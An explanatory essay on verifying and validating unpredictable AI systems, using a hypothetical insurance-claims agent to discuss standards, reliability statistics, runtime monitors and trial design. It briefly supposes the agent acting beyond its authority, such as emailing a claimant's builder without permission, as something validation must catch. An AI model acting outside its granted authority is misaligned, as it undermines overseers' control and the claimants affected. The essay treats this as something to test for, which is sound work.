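# Validating unpredictable AI systems: intended purpose, operating experience and calibrated trust

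## What do validation, verification and trust mean?

Engineers verify and validate a system before other people depend on it. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. Validation is gathering evidence that it serves its intended purpose in its conditions of use. Engineers developed both ideas for machinery and conventional software, and now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose individual outputs nobody can predict from the design. Much of the evidence about such systems comes from watching them work. Trust is the view that the people watching form of how far they can depend on what they see. The subject therefore uses terms from both engineering and the study of human behaviour.

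### Two questions and several standards

The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the engineering distinction between verification and validation its best-known form. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, Boehm (1984) used the question "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

His formal definitions in the same paper, which UC Irvine lecture slides reproduce, are less crisp. They define verification as comparing the output of one development phase with the requirements from the phase before, and validation as evaluating the finished software for compliance with the software requirements. The definition of validation fits oddly with the slogan, because software can comply with its written requirements and still be the wrong product, a problem the standards have never fully resolved.

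Engineers mostly use definitions published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). SEBoK, an online handbook of systems engineering, collects many of these definitions in *Verification (glossary)* and *Validation (glossary)*. The IEC also defines both terms in its online vocabulary, Electropedia, under *verification* and *validation* (2024). The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* reprints the wording from IEC 61508, the IEC's standard on safety-related electronic systems.

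| Standard | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9000 and the IEC vocabulary | Objective evidence that the system fulfils specified requirements | Objective evidence that it fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use or application |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 (2015) | Comparison of the system with its required characteristics | Activities that give confidence that the system can accomplish its intended use and goals in its operational environment |
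| IEEE 1012 (2004) | Evaluation of whether the products of a development phase satisfy the conditions set at its start | Evidence that the software satisfies its allocated requirements, solves the right problem and satisfies user needs |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Demonstration, phase by phase, that outputs meet the requirements for that phase | Demonstration that the system meets its safety requirements specification |

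The two middle standards have newer editions, and the newer edition of 15288 (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2023) still lists verification and validation as separate processes. The main definition in IEC 61508 (bottom row) refers to "a specific intended use", but a note beneath it equates validation with meeting the safety requirements specification. If the engineers who wrote that specification overlooked something, a system can pass both verification and validation and still fail the people who use it. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* objects that this leaves engineers with no word for software that meets its specification but acts wrongly in circumstances the specification doesn't cover.

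The blurring is common enough that Armstrong (2011) gave *Validation*, a talk to systems engineers, the subtitle "Losing its Differentiation". For AI, the draft technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025) ties validation to use. Verification is against specifications, and validation is against "the implied and explicit needs of end-users and organizations", which includes needs that nobody has written down. The draft cautiously describes each check as possible for "some" AI systems. The text was not yet final in February 2026, when ISO/IEC registered a second draft.

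In machine learning, "validation data" usually means data that developers hold back from training and use to compare candidate models. A good score on this data does not validate a system in the engineering sense. The AI vocabulary in ISO/IEC (2022) also distinguishes validation data from test data, which developers use to assess the final model.

### A component that met its specification

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, shows how much the two checks can differ. According to lecture slides from Chalmers, a Swedish university, a piece of code tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was larger, so the conversion overflowed, and the rocket disintegrated 40 seconds after launch.

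The code came from Ariane 4. Engineers had specified and checked it for that rocket, whose flight path never produced a number that large. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, but the code's requirements were not updated to account for this. The code therefore met its specification but was wrong for Ariane 5.

This could also be called a failure of verification, because an ordinary conformance test would have caught the overflow if someone had thought to write the new flight path into the component's specification. Validation does not depend on that, because it starts from how the component will be used. The IEC vocabulary allows the conditions of use to be "real or simulated", so running the component on the ground against a simulated Ariane 5 flight would have counted as validation. It would have exposed the fault whether or not the specification mentioned flight paths.

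*Verification and Validation (V&V)* describes the general pattern with a supplier and a buyer. The supplier sells a box that does some task and verifies that it does. The buyer needs the task done inside a particular larger system and has to check that the box will do it there. The supplier's evidence helps the buyer but does not replace that check.

### Purpose and profile

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to review household insurance claims. The agent reads the claimant's account, the photographs and the policy, then recommends paying, refusing or investigating further. During a trial, an experienced claims handler checks every recommendation before it takes effect. After 200 cases, the handler has judged 197 recommendations acceptable and 3 unacceptable.

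The insurer can use verification to check, for example, whether the agent always returns one of the three permitted recommendations or records the policy clause behind each refusal. But for a system of this kind, showing that it conforms to a specification is not enough to establish whether claimants get the right decisions.

The intended purpose of a system is its stated use, including its users, tasks and operating conditions. For the agent, this might be reviewing household claims below a certain value for handlers who can overrule it. If the insurer lets the agent pay claims without a handler involved, or gives it motor claims, the purpose has changed and the insurer needs new evidence. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* quotes an older edition of the IEC vocabulary, which likewise notes that different intended uses may call for several validations.

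A purpose statement sets out which cases the insurer's agent should handle, but not how many of each will arrive. That information is in the operational profile, which describes the kinds of cases a system meets in use and how often it meets each. In most weeks the agent may handle leaking pipes and stolen bicycles, but after a gale it may handle little except damaged roofs. Car makers use a related idea, the operational design domain, which sets out the conditions in which a driving system should function, such as certain roads, weather or times of day. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) recommends extending this idea to other autonomous systems. An operational profile also gives the frequency of each kind of case within those conditions, and a system's average success rate depends on those frequencies.

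### Two ways to be unpredictable

The position paper *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate indicators such as performance and safety, at any scale from one user's query to the whole field. The scale matters because a system can be predictable at one scale and unpredictable at another. For validation, a system is unpredictable if nobody can reliably predict its particular outputs or actions from its design and inputs, even if its average performance is measurable.

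Leahy and colleagues class an assembly-plant robot as automated rather than autonomous, even though it may operate independently and even intelligently, because its surroundings are so strictly controlled that engineers can predict everything it does. The claims agent's surroundings are not controlled in this way, since people describe their misfortunes to it in their own words.

The word "unpredictable" covers two quite different situations. In one, each output is random but the average is stable. Suppose long experience has shown that an insurer's agent fails on 2% of claims, at random. Nobody can tell which claims it will get wrong, but over 10,000 claims the insurer can expect about 200 failures, and the actual number will usually fall within 30 or so of that. The insurer can therefore set money aside and hire people to handle complaints.

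Now suppose the insurer knows much less about another agent. There is an 80% chance that its failure rate is 0.5%, and a 20% chance that the rate is 8%. The chance of failure on the next claim is again 2% (0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 8%), but the two agents differ over 10,000 claims. The second agent will produce either about 50 failures or about 800, so a reserve sized for the expected 200 would be too large or too small.

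The uncertainty about the second agent comes from limited knowledge, which Leahy and colleagues call epistemic uncertainty. More observation reduces it, because 200 trial cases would produce about 1 failure at the better rate and about 16 at the worse rate. No amount of observation removes the randomness of the first agent's individual outputs. An insurer that has just installed an agent usually faces both problems together, and the epistemic uncertainty is more dangerous because a single quoted average hides it.

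### Trust and its neighbours

Evidence about failure rates bears on trustworthiness, which is how well a system merits reliance for a given task. Trust is a person's attitude toward the system. In their 2004 review *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See defined it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A handler needs trust only when both conditions hold. One who could check every recommendation instantly and effortlessly would not need it, and neither would one who lost nothing when a recommendation was wrong.

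Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, put the relation between the two into a formula:

T(x, y) = Bₓ(TW_y)

Here x is the person who trusts, y is the one trusted, TW_y is y's trustworthiness, and Bₓ is what x believes about it. Because trust is a belief about trustworthiness, it can be too high or too low. The handler over-trusts the agent if they believe it can assess roof damage when it cannot, and under-trusts it if they doubt an ability it has. Trust calibration means matching the level of trust to the system's trustworthiness for the task.

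An influential alternative definition from Roger Mayer and colleagues, which Centeio Jorge and colleagues quote, describes trust as a "willingness" to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Willingness is already close to acting. Lee and See's "attitude" is more useful because it clearly separates what a person expects from what the person does.

Reliance is behavior: acting on a system's output or delegating a task to it. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. A handler with a hundred files due by evening may accept recommendations she distrusts. Another may trust the agent completely but still redo each file because company rules require it. An insurer that counts accepted recommendations is measuring reliance, and would be wrong to report the count as trust.

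*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) draws on experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues to describe how reliance goes wrong. Misuse is trusting an automated aid that performs worse than the person would alone, and disuse is distrusting one that performs better. Both depend on how the aid's performance compares with the person's, so trusting an agent could be misuse for an expert handler, while distrusting the same agent could be disuse for a novice.

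Abbass and colleagues also doubt that "trust" is the right word. In their view, a machine with no concept of trust can earn only confidence in its performance, and people blame the manufacturer when it fails. They present this as a guiding principle and accept that other researchers disagree. The choice of word matters little for validation, because the handler's expectation can be too high or too low whatever it is called, and the insurer will bear the cost of that error.

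Credibility is how believable a source or system appears, based on reputation, appearance or experience. Abbass and colleagues report that Huhns and Buell used a narrower definition, tying credibility to the information and reputation to its source. If the insurer has the agent write its reasons in fluent, courteous paragraphs, its credibility in the broader sense will probably rise, and handlers may come to trust it more, even if its trustworthiness as a judge of claims has not changed.

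### Counting successes

The 200 supervised cases are firmer evidence than fluent paragraphs. The simplest way to turn them into an expectation is Beta updating, which requires little more than counting successes and failures.

Let p be the unknown proportion of claims on which the agent gives an acceptable result. Before the trial the insurer has no reason to favour one value of p over another, so it spreads its belief evenly from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. Each acceptable result then multiplies the weight on every possible value of p by p itself, which favours high values. Each unacceptable result multiplies it by 1 − p, which favours low ones. After s acceptable and f unacceptable results the weights are proportional to

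pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ

This curve is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, and its mean is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

In effect, the insurer starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then adds the real ones as they come in. With no real cases, the expected success rate is 1/2. After one acceptable result it is 2/3, and after two it is 3/4, although the raw success rate is 100% in both cases. After the whole trial, with 197 acceptable results out of 200, it is 198/202, or about 0.98. The raw rate is 0.985, so the imaginary cases hardly matter by this stage. A more optimistic insurer who started with eight imaginary successes and two imaginary failures would get 205/210, which is still about 0.98.

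The calculation assumes that p is the same for every claim and that one result does not affect the next. It also yields only an average. Confidence bounds indicate how far the true rate might lie below 0.98. An "opinion" in subjective logic, a calculus for reasoning about trust, records that uncertainty as a separate quantity.

Even if all of this holds, 0.98 is not enough to show that the agent is fit for its purpose. Suppose that only 10 of the 200 claims concerned storm damage, and all 3 failures were among them. The agent then handled 7 of the 10 storm claims acceptably, and all 190 of the others. In a winter when half of all claims are for storm damage, that record suggests that only about 85 in 100 results would be acceptable, even though the agent has not changed.

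The count also gives every failure the same weight, so overpaying for a bicycle counts the same as refusing a family whose roof had come off. It relies on the handler's judgement of what is acceptable, and a handler may accept a refusal that is correct under the policy but incomprehensible to the claimant. Nobody has yet specified what success rate the purpose requires. If handlers working alone have a success rate of 0.99, an agent at 0.98 makes the service worse.

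## Why can verification not show that an unpredictable system fits its purpose?

To verify a system, engineers write down what it must do, describe it precisely enough to reason about, and show by proof or testing that it meets the requirements. They also make assumptions about the surroundings in which it will work, and assume that the system people use is the one they checked. Each step is laborious but possible for a lift controller, whereas every step is problematic for the insurer's claims agent.

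### Five obstacles

The first problem is writing down the requirements. The insurer wants the agent to treat claims as a reasonable handler would, but Leahy and colleagues point out that what people find obviously reasonable is very hard to turn into requirements. For example, a policy may cover "sudden" damage and exclude damage the owner should have prevented. Handlers apply such words by drawing on cases they have seen, and nobody has listed those cases.

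Even a precise requirement can be impractical to check. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Checking this directly would mean running unverified cars for long enough to measure their accident rate. Engineers of conventional systems instead derive separate requirements for the sensors, the control system and the parts that steer and brake. If the derived requirements leave something out, the car can still have too many accidents even though every part passes.

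Engineers then need a description of the system that they can reason about. In conventional software, the program itself serves as that description, because an engineer can find the line that compares a claim with the policy limit and follow what happens when the claim is above or below it. The claims agent runs on a language model, which learned its behaviour from examples. Its developer can inspect every one of its billions of numerical parameters, but nobody can identify the ones that make up the rule for storm damage, so engineers cannot use the parameters to show that the agent meets its requirements. Researchers have proved that some small neural networks meet requirements, such as networks that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft. Those networks take a few numbers as input, including speeds and angles, so engineers can define a requirement in terms of those numbers. A proof about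 the claims agent would need a similar definition of "the photograph shows wind damage", and there isn't one.

A single test run usually can't replace the missing proof, because language models typically pick each word by a weighted random draw. Given the same claim again, the agent may ask for a different document or reach a different recommendation. Passing a test once therefore doesn't show that the agent will pass it again, so engineers have to estimate the probability of a pass instead of recording a single result.

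The assumptions about the surroundings fail because the surroundings are open. Leahy and colleagues observe that designers cannot model aspects of an environment they don't know about. The insurer may have assumed, without writing it down, that a photograph shows the claimant's own house as it is. Once claimants start altering photographs with image generators, a proof that relied on this assumption is still correct but no longer applies to the claims the insurer receives.

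Suppose the insurer solved these problems and verified its system in March. In June the language model's supplier replaces it with a newer version, so the system in use is no longer the one the engineers checked. A system that learns from its own cases can change even without a new release. Leahy and colleagues suggest that a system should estimate how far such changes have weakened its verification and warn its users, or even rerun its own tests. They add that someone would then have to verify the part that re-verifies the system.

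### Running the same task again

Variation between runs is the easiest of these obstacles to measure. Suppose a burst tank has damaged eight identical flats in one building, and the agent has a 90% chance of handling each of the eight claims correctly. If the results are independent, the chance that all eight neighbours get the right answer is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Researchers call the probability of succeeding on all of k attempts pass^k (read "pass hat k"). Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which is much higher. If each run has a 90% chance of success, pass@8 is above 99.999%.

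In 2024, the benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks but had only a 25% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power would give about 2%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that this calculation is valid only if runs are independent. The calculation is also wrong when tasks differ in difficulty, because an agent that never fails on a quarter of the tasks will score at least 25% however many times they are repeated.

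*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs of one task from differences between tasks. The insurer needs to measure both. If the agent errs at random on one claim in ten, a second run may expose the error. If it errs every time on one kind of claim that makes up a tenth of the total, a second run will repeat the error, but the insurer can send those claims to a handler.

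Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested how consistently AI agents do work similar to the insurer's. They wrote 507 office tasks, of which 100 concerned car insurance and the rest retail, travel bookings, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. In each task, an agent talked to a customer or employee, played by a second language model, and looked up and changed records under a written policy. An attempt succeeded only if the final database had every required change and no others. A few tasks also had checks on the agent's final message. Each model attempted every task 20 times, starting from a fresh copy of the database each time, for a total of 10,140 attempts per model.

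Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 66.5% of attempts, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers put its average chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20 at 47.5%. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, that chance would have been about 0.03%. The figures roughly fit an agent that almost never fails on nearly half of the tasks and succeeds on about a third of its attempts at the others. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded on 57.4% of single attempts, within ten points of Opus 5, but its average chance of succeeding 20 times out of 20 was only 17.6%.

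Success rates also depended on the kind of work. Across the 14 models that the researchers had not trained further, car insurance was the hardest of the five areas, with an average success rate of 33%, compared with 59% for retail. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had success rates of 69% in retail and 8% in car insurance.

The simulated customers' wording varied from run to run, so the figures mix the agent's own inconsistency with its sensitivity to phrasing, both of which would matter to an insurer. A more serious limitation is that the researchers told these customers to cooperate and to stick to the facts they were given. Real claimants misremember things and change their minds, so real claims could well be harder.

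In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from success. They compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and average the results over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.64 if it succeeds on 90% of runs. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, the score means little without the success rate. The researchers applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models on two benchmarks. Their overall reliability score combines consistency with robustness to disturbances and with how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. That overall score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even though the models became much more capable.

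### What tests can show about a learned system

Running a system repeatedly is still testing, and Joseph Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that tests cannot give learned systems the assurance that proofs give traditional critical systems. Sifakis shared the 2007 Turing Award for developing model checking, an automatic way of verifying designs that gives stronger assurance than testing.

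Sifakis starts from an old principle in software engineering, that a failed test proves a system has a defect but no number of passed tests proves it has none. Tests can therefore show that the agent sometimes refuses valid claims, but not that it never does. With conventional software, engineers can supplement tests with proofs. Sifakis holds that neural networks can only be tested. The proofs about small networks show that this is slightly too strong, but it is fair for anything the size of a language model.

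Testers of ordinary software can also measure how much they have tested. They count the lines and branches their tests have exercised and write more tests for the rest. Sifakis argues that learned systems have no comparable coverage criteria. Car makers often quote the miles a driving system has covered in simulation, but he says this figure has no technical value unless someone shows which roads, weather and traffic those miles included and how they correspond to real driving. He finds it difficult to imagine any measure of coverage for questions in ordinary language. The insurer can at least count how many storm, theft and leak claims it has tried, and tests built around the intended purpose start from those counts.

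When a system's output is language, somebody also has to interpret it before calling it correct. Sifakis calls a system "technical" if a mathematical rule fixes which outputs are correct for each input, as with a chess program, and "non-technical" if its inputs or outputs are language or sensory data. People can agree that Paris is the capital of France, but they may disagree about whether a refusal is fair, and Sifakis holds that test results on such judgments have no objective value.

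Li, Ko and colleagues avoided most of this problem by checking the database instead of the conversation, since a claim record either has the right status or doesn't. Someone still had to decide the right status, but they did so once, in advance, and used the same answer for every model.

When the researchers did have to judge language, they measured how often people agreed. Two reviewers independently checked 120 messages from the simulated customers for unsupported or contradictory claims, using written criteria that the team had refined on 40 other messages. They agreed on 114 of the 120. A pair of language models doing the same job was less reliable. Both reviewers confirmed all 60 of the sampled messages that the models had passed, but each confirmed only about half of the 60 that the models had flagged. People can therefore judge language consistently, at least on a narrow question.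 Fairness is a broader question, so an insurer that tests for it should measure how often its judges agree.

Sifakis's last objection is to the common shortcut of testing a system on the hardest cases and assuming it will pass the easier ones. If a bridge holds a queue of loaded lorries, it will hold a car. This inference works only for a system that is rational in the sense that if it passes at one level of difficulty, it also passes at every lower level. He says experiments have shown that AI driving agents lack this property, and cites *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), which he wrote with three colleagues. That study tested four modular autopilots, built from separate components. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, is better evidence for his point because it added four "end-to-end"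 AI autopilots, in which a learned model handles most of the process from sensor data to driving.

In their simulations a car had to merge, change lanes or cross a junction ahead of an approaching vehicle, with a stationary vehicle on the road beyond, and the researchers varied the distances to both vehicles. Longer distances make the task easier, because every manoeuvre that is safe at shorter distances remains safe and some others become safe too. Yet all four AI autopilots sometimes failed at longer distances after passing at shorter ones. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases, in one or two of the four types of scenario for each autopilot. Apollo was the only modular autopilot with unsafe failures of this kind, in 3.9% of lane-change cases. The AI autopilot LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second car behind that one,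 at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the extra car should have made no difference.

Most failures still occurred near the boundary between waiting and going, where the decision is hardest. One autopilot failed there in 71.5% of its cases at junctions with yield signs. Hard cases are therefore still a good place to look for faults, but the results undermine the inference from passing a hard case to passing easier ones. The insurer's agent may correctly handle a claim for a collapsed roof with three disputed invoices and still get a claim for a stolen bicycle wrong, although the insurer cannot estimate how often from these autopilots' failure rates.

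### Behaviour and reasons

Sifakis divides the properties that make a system trustworthy into two groups. Engineers can define behavioural properties, such as safety, security and usefulness, by what goes into a system and what comes out. Cognitive properties concern how the system decides, and he holds that nobody can determine them from outside. An agent that states that the Earth is flat is lying only if it knows better. He writes the condition for dishonesty as

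says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

Agent x asserts p while knowing that p is false. A transcript shows what x said, but on his account only access to x's store of knowledge can show what x knew. Similarly, he argues that examiners license a person to drive after a short test because they assume that anyone who passes also understands the rules, reads other drivers' intentions and can use judgement when something unforeseen happens. They cannot assume this of a machine that passes the same test.

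The opposing view is that behaviour is the only evidence anyone has about machines or people. Alan Turing took roughly this view in 1950, when he proposed a test of conversation to replace the question of whether machines can think. A driving examiner infers what a learner knows from the learner's performance, and a court infers what a fraudster knew from what he wrote and did. But suppose the claims agent quotes one claimant the clause that covers flood damage, and an hour later tells another that the policy excludes it. If a human handler did this, we might suspect a lie. An agent whose answers vary from run to run may do it without deceit or ignorance. Sifakis has a point here, because inferring knowledge from behaviour relies on consistency, which the machine may lack.

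However, his own evidence counts against the strict version of his claim. He lists rationality as a cognitive property, and it includes the requirement that a system that passes a hard test also passes an easier one. The driving experiments showed, from the autopilots' behaviour alone, that they lacked this property. Observing behaviour can therefore show that a system lacks a cognitive property, though it can't prove that the system has one. By his own account, tests can't prove a behavioural property either, so the two groups are less different than he suggests.

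An agent's reasons still matter to the insurer because they affect how the agent will handle cases that nobody has tried. Suppose two agents refuse the same 12 claims in a trial, one because the policy excludes slow leaks and the other because the photographs are dark, as photographs taken under a sink tend to be. The trial does not distinguish the two agents, but when claimants buy phones with better cameras, the second agent will start to pay claims that it should refuse. A tester who suspects this can brighten the photographs and see whether the recommendation changes. This is also a behavioural test, but the tester would not think to run it without a hypothesis about how the agent decides.

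Sifakis would prefer agents that keep their goals, rules and knowledge in a form engineers can read. This would help only if the readable rules actually drive the decisions. He also says machines lack accountability, since they cannot suffer a penalty. Inspecting the agent's workings would not change that, and in practice the insurer has to answer for the agent's decisions.

### What verification can still establish

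Verification works well when engineers can read the rules that a part of the system follows and state its requirements exactly. They can often design the system so that such parts enforce the most important limits.

Suppose the insurer places a short conventional program between the agent and the bank. The program releases a payment only if the amount is at most 5,000 pounds and the receiving account belongs to the policyholder. Engineers can prove that no payment above 5,000 pounds gets through this program, whatever the agent recommends. Because the proof does not depend on the language model, the model's unpredictability does not weaken it. The proof assumes that the agent has no other route to the bank. Even then, the agent can still pay out 4,999 pounds for a bicycle worth 200.

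Runtime verification checks requirements while the system is working. A monitor might follow the agent's actions and raise an alarm whenever the agent sends a refusal without having opened the policy. Because it checks each run as it happens, the monitor still works after the supplier changes the model. But Leahy and colleagues stress that a monitor can detect a broken requirement without being able to decide what to do about it. A car whose brakes weaken could brake earlier, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Somebody has to choose this fallback and verify it as well. If the agent's fallback is to pass every doubtful claim to a human handler, a gale could leave hundreds of families waiting for three handlers.

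Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, two of Leahy's co-authors, have worked with other colleagues on verifying the part of an autonomous system that makes decisions. Their approach requires a decision program that is written in terms of beliefs, goals and plans and kept separate from the components that perceive and control. They apply model checking, which explores every state the program can reach. The model checker tries the possible combinations of beliefs, such as "another aircraft is approaching". A successful check proves that the program always chooses as the stated rules require, given its beliefs.

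An insurer could build a claims agent in which a language model reads the file and fills in ten yes-or-no findings, such as whether the policy was in force and whether wind caused the damage. A small program with written rules would then choose between paying, refusing and investigating. A computer can check all 1,024 combinations of findings in moments, so engineers could prove that the program never refuses a claim that is covered according to the findings. However, anything about the claim that doesn't fit into the ten findings would have no effect on the decision.

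The proof also does not show whether the findings are true. If the language model reports that wind lifted the roof tiles when the real cause was rotten timber beneath them, the program will follow its rules correctly and pay a claim it should have refused.

Every proof about a formal model has this gap. It shows that the requirement holds if the system and its surroundings behave as the model describes. It cannot show that they do behave that way, because no calculation within the model can compare it with a real roof. It also cannot show that the requirement captures what claimants need. Leahy and colleagues add that many autonomous systems maintain their own simplified representation of their surroundings, and that it is unclear how anyone could verify that representation either. Engineers can write a more detailed model, with separate terms for tiles, timber and wind speed, and prove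 more about it, but somebody then has to check each new term against real houses.

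## How is an AI system tested against its intended purpose?

To validate its agent, the insurer needs to try it on real claims. Before the first trial, the insurer has to decide what the agent is for, who suffers when it fails, which claims to try it on and what result would be good enough. If it decides these things after seeing the results, someone who wants the agent installed can make almost any result look acceptable.

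### Purpose, limits and harms

A purpose such as "reviewing household claims" is too vague to test. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state exactly which properties a system will have, what they assume about its surroundings and how dependable it will be, preferably in numbers. No system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so calling one "dependable" without these details means little.

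The insurer might write the following statement. The agent reviews claims of up to 5,000 pounds for damage or theft at a policyholder's home, which claimants submit in English with photographs. It recommends paying, refusing or investigating, and a trained handler with access to the whole file decides. The agent may read the file and the policy, but may not write to claimants, change records or send payments. Claims involving an injury go straight to a handler.

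The limits on what the agent may do need separate tests. Sifakis distinguishes goals that an agent completes, such as parking a car, from goals that it must respect throughout, such as never colliding with anything. For the agent, completing a review is the first kind of goal and staying within its authority is the second. An agent could email the claimant's builder without permission and still reach the right recommendation, and a test of the recommendation alone would miss the violation.

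The statement also makes the handler part of the system. If a system works properly only when people act in a certain way, the National Research Council wants the evidence to include an estimate of how likely they are to do so. It also warns that people can come to depend on a feature that nobody designed for that role, as when a pilot relies on a moving map that is not critical to the flight. Handlers who find the agent's summaries convenient may likewise stop opening the files, and the agent would then effectively be deciding claims without anyone having chosen to give it that job.

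The insurer next identifies the harms the system could cause. A wrongful refusal can leave a family unable to repair its roof, while a wrongful payment may cost the insurer a few hundred pounds. Unnecessary investigations delay valid claims, and claimants who write English poorly may face more of them. The Council recommends separating the crucial properties from the merely desirable ones and assuring them to different levels, because assuring all of them to the highest level costs too much. An insurer doing this alone will be tempted to rank harms by their cost to itself, so it should also consult some claimants.

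### Criteria before results

The insurer can now turn the purpose into claims that a trial could contradict. It might start with four, though it may need many more. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, including a consultant on underwater vehicles whose customer wanted to run one at the press of a button. The consultant said engineers would have to break that wish down into 250 testable parts.

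| Harm | Claim to test | Limit set before the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a valid claim | The agent rarely recommends refusal when a claim is valid | 1% of valid claims overall, and 2% in any category |
| Paying an invalid claim | Wrongful payments cost little | 1% of the total paid |
| Delay | Claimants get decisions sooner than they do now | Median wait of four days, down from six |
| Acting without authority | The agent only reads files and makes recommendations | No breaches during the trial |

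Testing the agent against the refusal limit requires someone to establish which claims are valid. Two experienced handlers can judge each file separately, without seeing the agent's recommendation, and a third can settle their disagreements. This takes more work than using past decisions as the correct answers, but it is a better method because past decisions include handlers' mistakes, and an agent that reproduced those mistakes would score well.

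The limits are judgements about how much harm is acceptable, and people judge this differently once they know the test results. If the agent wrongly refuses 1.4% of valid claims, a manager who has already announced its launch may decide that 1.5% is a sensible limit. The insurer may have a good reason to revise a limit, but it should then record the change and test the agent on new claims.

### Choosing the claims

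The trial claims should come from the operational profile. A simple random sample of last year's files does this automatically, but it will contain few examples of anything rare. If storms cause only 10% of claims, a random sample of 600 will include about 60 storm claims. The insurer can instead draw 200 claims from each category and weight the results by how common each category is in use:

overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

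Each w is a category's share of real claims, and each f is the agent's failure rate in that category. Suppose leaks make up 60% of claims, thefts 30% and storms 10%, and the agent fails on 2%, 1% and 12% of them respectively. The raw failure rate in the trial is 5% because the insurer deliberately included so many storm claims, while the weighted rate is 2.7%. The insurer should report both the weighted rate and the 12% failure rate for storm claims, since the agent's better performance on other claims doesn't help claimants with storm damage.

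In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI estimated failure rates using the mix of conversations people had with the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million outputs. The estimate assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. The insurer makes a similar assumption when it tests an agent on last year's claims, but letting people submit claims online through an AI agent may attract claims they previously didn't bother to make.

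It also needs to keep the trial claims away from whoever adjusts the agent. If a developer rewrites the agent's instructions after each failure and reruns the same 600 claims, the score will rise partly because the instructions now fit those claims.

### Handlers, claimants and what is left over

The insurer cannot tell how well handlers will decide with the agent's help by testing the agent alone. Suppose the agent gives the wrong recommendation on 20 out of 1,000 claims. Handlers correct 10 of these, but they also overrule 10 recommendations that were right. Claimants still receive 20 wrong decisions, as many as if the insurer had followed the agent every time, and the insurer has also paid for the handlers' time.

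The insurer could begin with a silent trial, in which handlers work as usual and never see the agent's recommendations. This reveals the agent's errors without exposing anyone to them. It could then assign incoming claims at random to handlers with the agent and handlers without it, and compare the decisions, the waiting times and the number of successful complaints. The handlers should have their normal workload, because they will miss more mistakes when they have more files to check. The test should also include claimants. The insurer can ask those whose claims were refused to explain in their own words why they were refused and what they could do about it.

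Finally, the insurer records what it has not tested. For example, the trial may have run from April to August without a major gale, or no claimant may have used a translation app. The record should also give the language model's version and the instructions it ran on. The record is useful only if it affects what the agent may do. For instance, the insurer could send every claim made during a gale to a handler until it has evidence about such claims. Bosch and colleagues propose a general version of this rule as a hypothesis for others to test. They expect trouble when an organisation gives AI more authority than the organisation's checks, oversight and skills can support, and needless friction when it gives AI less.

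### Construct validity and external validity

A careful trial can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In the earlier example, the insurer asked one handler to judge the agent's recommendations, and the handler found 197 out of 200 acceptable. If the handler read the agent's well-written reasons first, that figure may partly measure how persuasive the reasons were. A multiple-choice quiz on the policy would have a different weakness, because an agent can know every clause and still fail to recognise a rotten roof in a photograph.

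Many published tests of language models have this kind of problem. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Roughly half of the benchmarks aimed to measure a concept, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definition was vague or disputed. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Bean and colleagues also criticise benchmarks that reuse existing questions because they are readily available. For example, the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's score on them is weak evidence of how well it handles harder arithmetic.

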